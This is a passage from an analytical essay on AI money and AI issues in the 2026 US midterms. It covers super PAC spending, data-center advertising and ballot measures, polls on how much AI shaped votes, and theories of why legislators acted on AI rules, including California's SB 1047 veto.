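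Only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which wants AI regulated, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data center buildout. The AI groups may also have been using the same tactic as the crypto groups, which had long put small sums behind near-certain winners to earn their loyalty and improve their own win rates, as White (2026) describes in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The backlash may have made Leading the Future more cautious, but it was already backing sure winners and claiming their victories as its own in the March primaries, months before the worst of the backlash, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*.

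### New York's 12th district

The networks spent about two-fifths of their primary money supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for the Manhattan seat in Congress that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan, or about $13 million if Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both sides is right.

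Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, who lost to Micah Lasher in June by a few thousand votes. Lasher also favored strong AI rules. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, and in the autumn he endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, argued that Leading the Future's attack on Bores had backfired. He said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the group got involved, and that the backlash almost won him the race. He also found it telling that the group did not celebrate. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really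 served to elevate the issue of AI".

Calvin's account is plausible, since being the chief target of AI billionaires gave Bores national attention and an easy story to tell. But at least $13 million of friendly advertising could lift an obscure candidate out of single digits without any backlash, and the attack ads could also have cost him the last few thousand votes. Because both campaigns reached the same voters at the same time, the result can't separate the effects of the friendly ads, the attack ads and any backlash. The networks' own polls don't settle the question either. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that when the two networks had spent $2.55 million between them, Public First's poll showed Bores ahead, Leading the Future's did not, and each network said its ads were working.

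The primary is an even poorer test of whether voters want AI regulated, because a New Yorker who cared only about that issue could reasonably have voted for either man. The result would have been more informative if Bores had lost to someone who opposed the RAISE Act.

Leading the Future may not have been spending mainly to win the seat. Hashim wrote when the group launched that it aimed to discourage politicians from regulating AI, and an $8 million attack on one state legislator is a warning to the others. But the race also showed that writing an AI law could attract even more money in support, and Lasher, at least, did not seem frightened.

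### AI money without AI messages

In other primaries, the networks often supported candidates without mentioning AI to voters. A Los Angeles Times report carried by ArcaMax quoted an AI-funded ad for an Oregon congresswoman: "Standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs, Val Hoyle doesn't back down." In Texas in March, Public First backed the Democrat Colin Allred and the Republican Alex Mealer, who both had little public record on AI. Public First told Transformer that both had expressed strong views in private.

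White's figures for three House races show where some of the money went.

| Primary | AI-related spending | Outcome of the primary |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado 8th, Democratic | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel from You Can Push Back, a crypto billionaire's group focused on AI regulation | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2nd, Republican | $960,000 for Rhett Marques from Public First | Marques won |
| North Carolina 1st, Republican | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout from Leading the Future | Buckhout won |

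Groups on both sides of the AI debate could buy a candidate useful advertising. But if the ads were about drug prices and jobs, the victories are not evidence of what voters think about AI. The choice of subject is more interesting, because both networks could afford to test any message and had good reason to want AI to matter, yet they ran ads about other subjects in races such as Hoyle's.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, campaigned on AI. The White House had pressed him to drop a bill on AI transparency. He ran for the state Senate, attacked the AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money, and won in June. His victory shows that a Republican could defy Trump on AI and still win, though Republican voters may have liked him for other reasons. On the same day, Representative Blake Moore beat a Utah challenger who had tried to make a huge proposed data center the central issue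 of the race. Moore had not opposed the project and had argued that data centers mattered for national security.

### How much advertising

Most campaign ads in 2026 were about the economy. *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living*, an academic count of ad airings by the Wesleyan Media Project, found that 36% of Democratic House ads mentioned the cost of living and 35% mentioned health care. Immigration was the most common topic in Republican ones, at 40%.

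Campaign ads about AI focused on data centers. From January to August, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on ads mentioning data centers in races for governor, House and Senate, according to an NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Of that, $22 million supported Republicans and $21 million supported Democrats. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports that spending on data center ads in the general election had reached $173 million by the end of October, with Democrats accounting for $140 million and Republicans for $28 million. AdImpact, which tracked the ads for both analyses, could not find one that made an openly positive case for data centers.

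Georgia accounted for much of the early balance between the parties, since more than half of the money Republicans had spent on the subject went there. Most of the data center ads in the governor's race attacked Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones and presented data centers as a symbol of his alleged corruption, so Republican professionals, too, thought that data centers could hurt a candidate with Republican voters. Jones lost the Republican runoff in June to the businessman Rick Jackson.

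Even $173 million is only about 1.5% of the $11.6 billion that AdImpact expected campaigns to spend on all political ads in the cycle, a projection cited in *The Midterm Campaigns' Closing Arguments* (Beeton, 2026). The share of attention may be even lower, because one ad can cover several subjects. For example, an ad for David Crowley, the Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin, included promises that he would lower costs, make housing affordable and stop data centers from raising energy bills.

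Tech Oversight found that 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns, across 136 races, used what it calls tech accountability messages. The messages appeared in 74% of the districts that the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, the party's House campaign arm, most hoped to take from Republicans, and in 86% of toss-up Senate races. These shares are less significant than they sound, because one ad was enough for a race to count and campaigns in close races run more ads about everything. The search terms also included "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", so an ad about children and social media would count even if it had nothing to do with AI.

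Candidates' websites suggest similarly broad but shallow interest. In a Washington Post count described by Gizmodo, candidates listed AI and data centers among their issues in 40% of races, slightly below the share for guns. Candidates can add an issue to their websites at almost no cost, but an ad about data centers uses money they could have spent on one about health care.

### Bills, jobs and the end of the world

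The messages themselves were mostly about money. In January, Democrats were still arguing over whether to attack technology billionaires or present themselves as friends of innovation, as Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reported. By August, the climate group Climate Power was urging the party's national committees to use the backlash against data centers, and argued that "Trump owns the party's position" among Republicans, according to Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026). MPR News, White and Curi (2026), in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*, describe ads and campaigns such as these:

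| Subject | Message | Paid for by |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida, will protect families from data centers that raise utility rates | A Donalds PAC, more than $2.5 million |
| Tax breaks and bills | Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is "the face of data centers" | Supporters of his Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, millions of dollars |
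| State AI laws | Four House Republicans voted to block state AI rules | Tomorrow Together, $4 million |
| Praise for AI | AI is good, and Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it for their own benefit | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, $81,000 spent on the Kansas Senate race |

Jobs were an awkward subject because Democrats could warn that AI would replace workers, while Trump and many other Republicans argued that data centers would create jobs. A Republican operative told NPR that the party's most popular answer was to allow data centers as long as they paid for their own energy. A candidate can give that answer without saying anything about what companies use the data centers for.

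Tomorrow Together's ads came closer to AI policy. They attacked four members from swing districts for voting in May 2025 for a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In polls the group commissioned, majorities in all four districts said that candidates' positions on AI mattered to their vote. Asking about one issue at a time gives weak evidence of voters' priorities, and the group had a stake in the result because it was about to spend $4 million on the assumption that these positions mattered.

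Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, was a rare exception. In October he called AI "the existential crisis of our time" and proposed banning superintelligent AI and AI that improves itself. The Future of Life Institute's signatories had asked for something similar a year earlier. El-Sayed evidently thought he could say this in a competitive race without ruining his chances. But the proposal was one part of a long platform, and Michigan voters were also seeing many ads about data centers.

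A few Republicans in Congress also backed measures against loss of control over AI, including Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting him in the autumn, so it either did not see the bill as much of a threat or cared more about having an ally in a safe seat than about being consistent.

Campaigns spent most of their AI advertising money on data center messages, which were among the weaker AI messages in Blue Rose Research's tests. That may have been a mistake, but campaigns may also have known that these messages work better in some places than a national test could show. Data centers matter most to people who live near them, and over half of the general election spending on these ads was in Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Attacks on an opponent's record may also work better than the promises that the firm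 tested.

Tech Oversight argues that more than 130 campaigns are unlikely to all be mistaken, because campaigns test messages carefully before buying ads. But the campaigns did not reach their conclusions independently. Party committees and allied groups circulate the same memos and polls, and consultants copy what seems to be working elsewhere, so if the shared advice was wrong, all the campaigns would have been wrong too.

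### Claims about AI and the result

After the election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Stan also reports, citing a Fortune tally, that most Republicans backed by either side of the AI fight lost. If Republicans backed by safety groups also lost, a bad year for their party explains the losses better than their views on AI do.

White found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. This record is weaker evidence about AI than it appears, because more than $64 million of the $74.7 million these groups spent on the losing side was crypto money in the Ohio Senate race. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), a fuller analysis nine days later, found that the industry groups' claims of success rest largely on candidates who were going to win anyway.

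Almost everyone who offered a verdict had something to gain from it. Public First and Leading the Future both need donors to believe their money works. Tech Oversight wants Democrats to believe they owe their majority to voters angry with technology companies, and it warned them against "light-touch approaches" once in office. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, when his company's president had become an embarrassment for donating so much.

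In August, the Republican Senate campaign committee sent leading AI companies a memo saying that anger over data centers was hurting Husted and that politicians everywhere would avoid them if he lost (Axios, *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies*, 2026). The committee was trying to save a seat, so it had reason to alarm companies that could help. But Husted did lose, and politicians may now believe the memo whether or not data centers caused his defeat.

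Some politicians had begun to change how they talked about AI before the vote. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania declared his state "all in on AI" in 2025, but by August 2026 he was calling for new guardrails. Posts about technology on X by 21 Democrats who might run for president in 2028 nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October, according to *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026). A nonprofit that wants technology regulated commissioned the count. The Democrats' press releases on technology most often covered data centers and banning phones in schools.

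## What voters did in November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026. Three days later, while some states were still counting votes, *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) put their totals at 54 Senate seats and 259 of the 435 House seats.

Two surveys of voters seem to contradict each other about AI's part in that result, but both can be true because they asked different things. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. A week after the vote, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI was "literally the bottom option" in his firm's polling, with 1% naming it as what drove their vote (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

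### Rating an issue or picking one

In the exit poll, voters rated each issue separately. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) cites NBC News figures showing that 23% called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major one. NBC and CBS have shared exit-poll interviews in past elections, and both reported that 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, so their figures probably come from the same interviews.

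Government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90% of voters, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74%, immigration enforcement for 73%, and AI and data centers for 56%. These shares add up to 382%, so the average voter gave one of the top two ratings to nearly four of the five issues. The shares for AI and data centers and for the cost of living overlap by at least 45 points, so at least four in five of the voters who rated AI and data centers that highly did the same for the cost of living.

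Buchanan's phrase "bottom option" suggests that Cygnal's respondents chose from a list. Newsweek's account of his remarks gives neither the question's exact wording nor the number of people interviewed, so the 1% deserves little weight on its own. But two other polls in which people picked one issue, one by TrueDot for OpenAI and one by NBC, also produced very low figures. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes the NBC poll.

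| Survey, 2026 | Who answered | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | People voting in the midterms | Rated AI and data centers as a factor in their vote | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll | About 80,000 voters in all 50 states | Said whether AI data centers were crucial | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, October 29 | 1,952 registered voters | Named the most important issue in their vote | 3% data centers, 14th of 15 issues |
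| NBC poll, October | Voters | Named the country's most important issue | 3% AI data centers |
| Cygnal, after the election | Voters | Named what drove their vote | 1% AI |

Suppose the same 1,000 voters had answered both kinds of question. The numbers below are invented, except that the ratings match NBC's.

| Voters | How they rate AI and data centers | What they name as the main reason for their vote |
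|---|---|---|
| 440 | A minor factor or none | Another issue |
| 330 | A major factor | The cost of living, which they rate as crucial |
| 220 | A crucial factor | Corruption, which they also rate as crucial and care about more |
| 10 | A crucial factor | AI |

In the first poll, AI and data centers would be a crucial or major factor for 56% of voters (330 + 220 + 10 = 560 out of 1,000). In the second, AI would have driven the votes of 1%. The results would differ even though nobody in the example changed their mind or answered carelessly.

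The polls also differed in subject, since exit pollsters asked about data centers while Buchanan referred to AI. A woman who voted against her senator because of a data center planned behind her house could call data centers crucial in one poll and pick "cost of living" in the other, if she was thinking of her power bill.

The AP Voter Poll is the best check on the networks' figures because the Associated Press runs it separately. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports a sample of about 80,000 voters. About one in four chose "crucial", which is close to NBC's 23% and well below the shares for corruption and the cost of living. Sampling error is very small in a poll of that size, but respondents may still overstate an issue's importance.

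TrueDot tested how readily people say an issue influenced their vote. It split its sample at random and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in that second half, 33% said that data centers had influenced them.

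The 24-point gap is far too large to be chance. Asking "how much" implies that there was some influence, and many people accept that premise. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a low figure, but the random split keeps the comparison fair whoever paid for it. The second version may also understate the influence, since a voter who gave data centers a little thought among ten other things could reasonably answer no. If the exit poll's 56% is inflated in the same proportion, data centers had some influence on about 32% of voters and were the main concern of perhaps 1% to 3%.

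### The ballot measures

The election reference site Ballotpedia counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centers and rejected 13 that would have supported or helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

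Lundry, using a longer list, counts 46 wins out of 47 in ten states. The median result was about 77% for restriction. Ohio had 21 measures and Illinois had seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

Some measures began with a petition. In February the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers, and residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on all four rezonings. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but voters still overturned every rezoning by about 80%. In other places the local government put the question on the ballot itself. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the tracker that Lundry built, lets readers sort the measures by these two routes.

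The places that voted were not a random sample of the country, so the 46 wins can't be used to forecast results in 47 towns chosen at random. Residents are unlikely to organise a petition unless a developer has shown interest or they fear that one will, and a town that welcomes its data center has no reason to hold a vote. The places were also small. About 260,000 people voted on the 47 measures, an average of about 5,500 each. Even if all of them had been single-issue voters, they would have made up well under 1% of the national electorate.

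However, opinion in these towns may not have been unusual. The side favoring restrictions took 73% of all votes cast on the measures, close to the 76% of voters nationwide who told exit pollsters they opposed a data center in their community. Support for gun background checks in Maine was lower in the 2016 vote than in the polls, but opposition to data centers was only slightly lower, which suggests that people meant what they told pollsters about data centers.

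The margins depended on what voters had to decide.

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rule that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

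The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, required a very large data center seeking a tax break to post a bond first. It passed with 87%. Lundry concludes that voters say no to a data center they can picture, and that votes on procedure are closer. That may be right, but the procedural measures also affected issues besides data centers. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, residents had to adopt zoning for the whole township to get any say over a data center planned at an old power plant. The measure passed with only 53%, and some people may have voted no mainly because they disliked zoning.

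### Opposition in both parties

In the CBS exit poll, majorities of all three groups opposed a local data center: 62% of Republicans, 78% of independents and 87% of Democrats. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, also saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted on the ballot measures.

Republican opposition looks less firm when people can decline to take a side. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites an October CNBC poll about a data center within ten miles of home. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 40% were opposed, 29% were in favour, and nearly a third had no firm view. Among Democrats, 80% were opposed and 4% were in favour. Distance and date also matter. In July, before much of the campaign, a Politico poll reported in Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* found that 33% of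 Trump voters and 53% of Harris voters opposed a data center within three miles.

Most Republicans who opposed data centers still voted Republican, as CBS News points out. Ballot measures made this easy, because a Republican could vote against a data center and for the party's candidates on the same ballot. Suppose 75% of a township votes to ban data centers and 65% votes for the Republican candidate for Congress. If everyone votes on both questions, at least 40% must have voted for both the ban and the Republican, since the two shares add up to 140%. A Republican incumbent who supports data centers could therefore keep the seat comfortably even if most voters there oppose them.

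Agreement across party lines is therefore good evidence that voters supported a policy, but weak evidence that the issue affected election results, especially since many candidates in both parties had turned against data centers by the autumn.

### Is it fear of AI?

When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about building data centers nationally, they split 40% to 40%. Opposition rose to 52% for data centers in New Jersey and 65% for their own town, Lundry reports. At least 25 points of that local opposition came from people who did not oppose data centers nationally, so the location must have mattered to them. Someone who opposes data centers because AI might escape human control should oppose them everywhere, since a model trained in Virginia would be as dangerous to a family in New Jersey as one trained nearby.

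Other people wanted AI but not data centers. In the CNBC poll, nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27% wanted a pause, but only 29% would support a data center near their home. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found in September that most Americans reported using AI at least once a day. Americans' views of AI were mixed and had worsened since December, while their views of data centers were overwhelmingly unfavorable.

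In polls, people's reasons for concern about data centers are mostly local and practical. TrueDot's respondents were most worried about higher electricity bills (23%), followed by harms from AI (15%), strain on the power grid (15%) and water use (13%). In a University of Houston poll that Lundry cites, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their bill. University of Massachusetts researchers asked 1,000 adults in August to explain their views in their own words. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), their article in Talking Points Memo, reports that 28% raised environmental harm, such as the use of scarce water, and 15% raised noise and other damage to their quality of life.

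The effect of electricity bills on support for data centers may be overstated. An April poll in Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) found that support depended more on whether people thought a data center would make their community a better place to live than on any other single factor. That judgment can include traffic, noise, jobs and the look of the place, so it partly overlaps with the other factors.

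If higher bills were the only reason people opposed data centers, money should win them over, but the evidence that it does is mixed. In *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, Chalfant (2026) reported that companies could weaken support for statewide moratoriums by promising to cover electricity costs and limit environmental damage. In June, the AI Policy Institute had found much less support for a local ban when the alternative included safeguards. But a November poll in Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) suggested that payments to residents did not win them over, and that Trump's proposed "data center dividend" had backfired. People may respond better to promises to prevent harm than to payments for tolerating it.

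Distrust probably explains part of the rest. In TrueDot's poll, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centers themselves. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes data centers as a proxy for larger arguments about inequality and the power of technology billionaires. People in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" and said nobody works there. Some wondered whether the data centers would be used to collect more personal information. When he told them that data centers also power services such as GPS and Netflix, they replied that those already seemed to be working fine.

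Some of the opposition to data centers comes from unease about AI. Persily thought that broader anxieties about the technology shaped how people saw the facilities. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard voters complain less about any particular use of AI than about a world "spinning faster" and out of their control. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked people to rate how much each of several factors, including AI development, had influenced their view of data centers. Most supporters and most opponents had weighed five or more factors, so a poll that records only the main worry will miss people for whom AI came second or third. But rating factors separately encourages people to give each one some weight, as they did in the exit poll.

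Leaving AI out of a poll question may also affect the answers. In May, Napolitan News Service (2026) told 1,000 registered voters that data centers power the internet for things like remote work, telehealth and streaming, and did not mention AI. It found 49% in favour of a data center in their community and 40% opposed. This is the most favourable result of any poll here, and the omission of AI may be one reason. But the question also listed benefits and no drawbacks, which would raise support too. A pollster could test the effect of the omission by giving half a sample the same description with AI included.

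TrueDot's 15% is the nearest thing to an estimate of the share of people whose main worry about data centers is AI. That group includes people worried about lost jobs, deepfakes or children's chatbots, so the share mainly worried about losing control of AI must be smaller. Local bans do little to reduce that danger because a company turned away by one county can build in another. They could slow AI development only if enough places adopted them to make computing power scarce, and few voters seem to have had that in mind.

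### Did AI help the Democrats?

In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) wrote for TIME that anger over data centers had helped fuel Democratic victories. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the wins "at least partly" to growing anxiety about AI and technology. The Massachusetts researchers argued that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have contributed. Transformer judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Lundry called the midterms an affordability election and data centers the part of the affordability issue that voters could see.

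Several prominent results fit the first view. Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate seat by about five points after a campaign that tied his opponent to data centers. Democrats who took hard lines on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Garofalo's *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (2026) lists other reasons to expect a Democratic win: high prices, the war in Iran and its effect on gasoline, and the usual midterm swing against the president's party. Democrats also took governorships in Iowa and Nevada and a Senate seat in South Carolina, and a party that gains almost everywhere can win with nearly any message.

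Data centers could have decided the Ohio Senate race only if about 2.5% of voters switched from Jon Husted to Brown because of them. That is possible in a state where 71% told Bowling Green State University they favoured a temporary ban on new data center construction, as Trapnell reports. In the exit poll, people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Brown, but so did people who rated the economy badly (CBS News, 2026), and many voters must have been in both groups.

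The national version of this evidence has the same weakness. CBS said that opposition to data centers benefited Democrats because most opponents voted for them. But most opponents would vote Democratic even if data centers had not changed a single vote, because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centers. For example, an electorate of 36 Democrats, 28 independents and 36 Republicans would tie if everyone with a party voted for it and the independents split evenly, whatever they thought of data centers. If each group opposed data centers at the rate in the exit poll, about 75 of the 100 voters would be opponents, and 42 of those, or 56%, would vote Democratic.

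Climate Power, the climate group that had urged Democrats to campaign on data centers, published a Hart Research survey of battleground voters after the election. Democrats led by 21 points on the issue, on which neither party had led in August, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Voters said, by 56% to 20%, that Trump and the Republicans put data centers ahead of the American people. The change since August suggests that the Democrats' campaign influenced voters. But voters who were already angry with Trump may simply have extended that anger to data centers, and a party can lead on an issue without gaining votes from it.

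The evidence from advertising points the other way, but it is no stronger. Reason, which argued that this was a data center election, conceded that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. It suggested this was because Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the message no longer set Democrats apart. Another likely explanation is that campaigns advertise most in difficult races, where candidates would do worse than colleagues in safe seats whatever their ads were about.

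Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, which suggests that a change of position can explain little about the results.

Transformer's conclusion fits the polls and results best. The data center issue could have added a point or two for Democrats in places where a project was nearby and the candidates disagreed about it, but nothing published so far shows that it did.

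### Separating AI from the economy and the president

Researchers could begin to test whether data centers affected votes by looking at individual exit poll responses. Among independents who disapproved of Trump and thought the economy was bad, they could compare those who opposed data centers with those who didn't. If 80% of the opponents and 79% of the others voted Democratic, data centers probably made little difference. A result of 80% against 65% would suggest that they mattered, though the groups might still differ in some way the poll did not measure.

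Local results could give stronger evidence. Suppose the Democratic share rose by seven points between 2022 and 2026 in precincts near a proposed data center, and by five points in precincts with similar voters, incomes and power bills but no proposal. The extra two points would be a reasonable estimate of the proposal's local effect. Companies choose sites for reasons that may also affect politics, such as cheap land, so the best comparison would be with places where a company announced its plans just after the election. That comparison would still miss any anger at AI that was equally strong everywhere.

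Some counties publish anonymous records of individual ballots. In places that voted on a data center, these records would show how many people who voted to restrict it also voted for a Republican, and whether they voted against their party more often than their neighbours did. Surveys that followed the same people from 2024 to 2026 could show whether those who turned against data centers did so before or after turning against Trump.

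None of this would isolate AI risk unless pollsters also asked about it separately. The exit poll combined AI and data centers in one item. Voters who feared superintelligence and those who feared higher power bills could both call it crucial, and the published results don't separate them.

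## What elected officials did with broad but low-priority support

A governor who vetoes a popular AI bill risks little if almost nobody chooses candidates based on AI. Yet by the end of 2025, California and New York had passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 against blocking such laws. Politicians may have acted because the public wanted rules, or for largely unrelated reasons.

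### Quiet politics and anticipated anger

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied corporate takeover rules, which matter a great deal to company managers and very little to voters. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, a chapter of his book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2010) argues that the more the public cares about an issue, the less influence business has over it. Another chapter, *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay*, attributes this to politicians' unwillingness to take on fights that will win them few votes. Parties also have little incentive to develop expertise on such issues, so they defer to managers, who already have it.

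*Quiet politics* (2011), a book review, describes a Dutch committee on corporate governance that managers dominated. The committee gave the managers what they wanted most by leaving companies' defences against hostile takeovers in place, even though it looked like a failure.

Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, added that voters can influence governments only when governments think voters are paying attention. Voters could therefore have the same influence even if a politician is wrong to think they are watching. He also noted that business loses influence when companies disagree, and that Danish unions had also succeeded with quiet methods. By the same reasoning, a well-informed AI safety group with a few friendly legislators might get a law passed without public pressure.

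A rival theory is that politicians respond to opinion before it becomes important. Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson (1995), in *Dynamic Representation*, found that American policy follows changes in public opinion, both because elections replace some politicians and because others anticipate how current opinion could affect them at a later election. The political scientist V. O. Key used the term "latent" for opinion that people have not yet acted on. In his example, which Rottinghaus (2009) retells in *Expanding the Measure of Congruency*, people who dislike burglary leave the police chief alone until there is a wave of burglaries, and then try to get him sacked, so a sensible chief acts before the wave. Similarly, a senator might support AI safety rules because she expects a serious accident and doesn't want to have voted against them.

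Rottinghaus tested this idea by comparing policy statements by presidents from Eisenhower to Clinton with later polls. He counted a statement as a success if a majority agreed with it and no poll from the year before could have guided the president. Presidents succeeded more often on salient issues and near elections. Elected officials may therefore be worst at anticipating opinion on the low-salience issues where Culpepper expects business to win.

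State legislators' votes give some reason to doubt both theories. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, compared 4,192 legislators' votes with referendum results on the same 33 laws. Legislators voted with the majority of their district 66% of the time. When their ideology conflicted with the district's view, they followed their ideology 72% of the time, and neither close races nor media attention made a reliable difference. Opponents forced all 33 laws to a referendum, so legislators probably vote with their districts more often on ordinary laws.

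*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) finds that state policies overall match majority opinion only about half the time. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* reports that they match more often on salient issues and that states are more likely to change a policy when the majority is lopsided. Lopsided majorities supported rules for AI, but the issue was not salient.

### The veto of SB 1047

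California's SB 1047 would have made AI companies liable if they skipped required safety measures and their technology then caused major harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, dropped a proposed regulatory division on industry advice. Bustamante records that the bill passed in late August 2024, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

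Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both used polls. David Binder Research polled Californians for the bill's supporters, and Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported a national poll commissioned by one of its sponsors. Opponents cited a poll described by Rosenblatt (2024) in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. Respondents to that poll heard that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines and that companies might leave the state, but they heard no argument for the bill.

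After publishing its own *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the AI Policy Institute wrote new questions with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the results.

| Poll, 2024 | Whose poll | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | Supporters | 77% | not reported |
| AI Policy Institute, July | Supporters | 59% | 20% |
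| Rosenblatt, August | Cited by opponents | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute and Ball, September | Both sides | 62% | 25% |
| YouGov, September (national) | A sponsor of the bill | 80% | not reported |

The joint poll deserves the most weight because its question gave arguments from both sides. But support was less firm than the 62% figure suggests. After respondents heard which well-known people and groups were on each side, 48% agreed with the supporters and 33% with the critics. The AI Policy Institute also acknowledged that AI was less salient than other political issues.

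Michigan Public (2024) reported that OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, and trade groups for Google and Meta lobbied against the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) put Facebook and Google's combined spending on state lobbying at nearly $800,000 in the first half of the year, though that also covered dozens of other policies. Several technology investors and executives had also given more than $100,000 each to Newsom's campaign against a recall, including Ron Conway, who later donated to the super PAC Leading the Future. But the industry was divided, since Musk supported the bill and Anthropic came to favor it after amendments.

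Twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom said of California's AI industry, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About Chilling Effect of AI Bill* (2024). In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them, and he did not mention public opinion. He told the Los Angeles Times that his decision on a bill like this depended on how persuasive the last person on the call had been.

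Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side Of The Story*, based on accounts from anonymous supporters of the bill, blames Conway and other donors for the veto. The supporters had an obvious grievance and no direct proof. Still, Newsom's remark suggests that access to him mattered, and donors had far more access than ordinary voters.

The veto fits Culpepper's theory, but the votes in the legislature do not, because the bill's opponents lost heavily there on an issue few voters were following. Astral Codex Ten credits popular support and a long list of endorsements for the bill's passage. The joint poll can't have helped, since its interviews took place two weeks after the legislature finished voting. The earlier polls might have helped, but Wiener's colleagues may simply have agreed with him.

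### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

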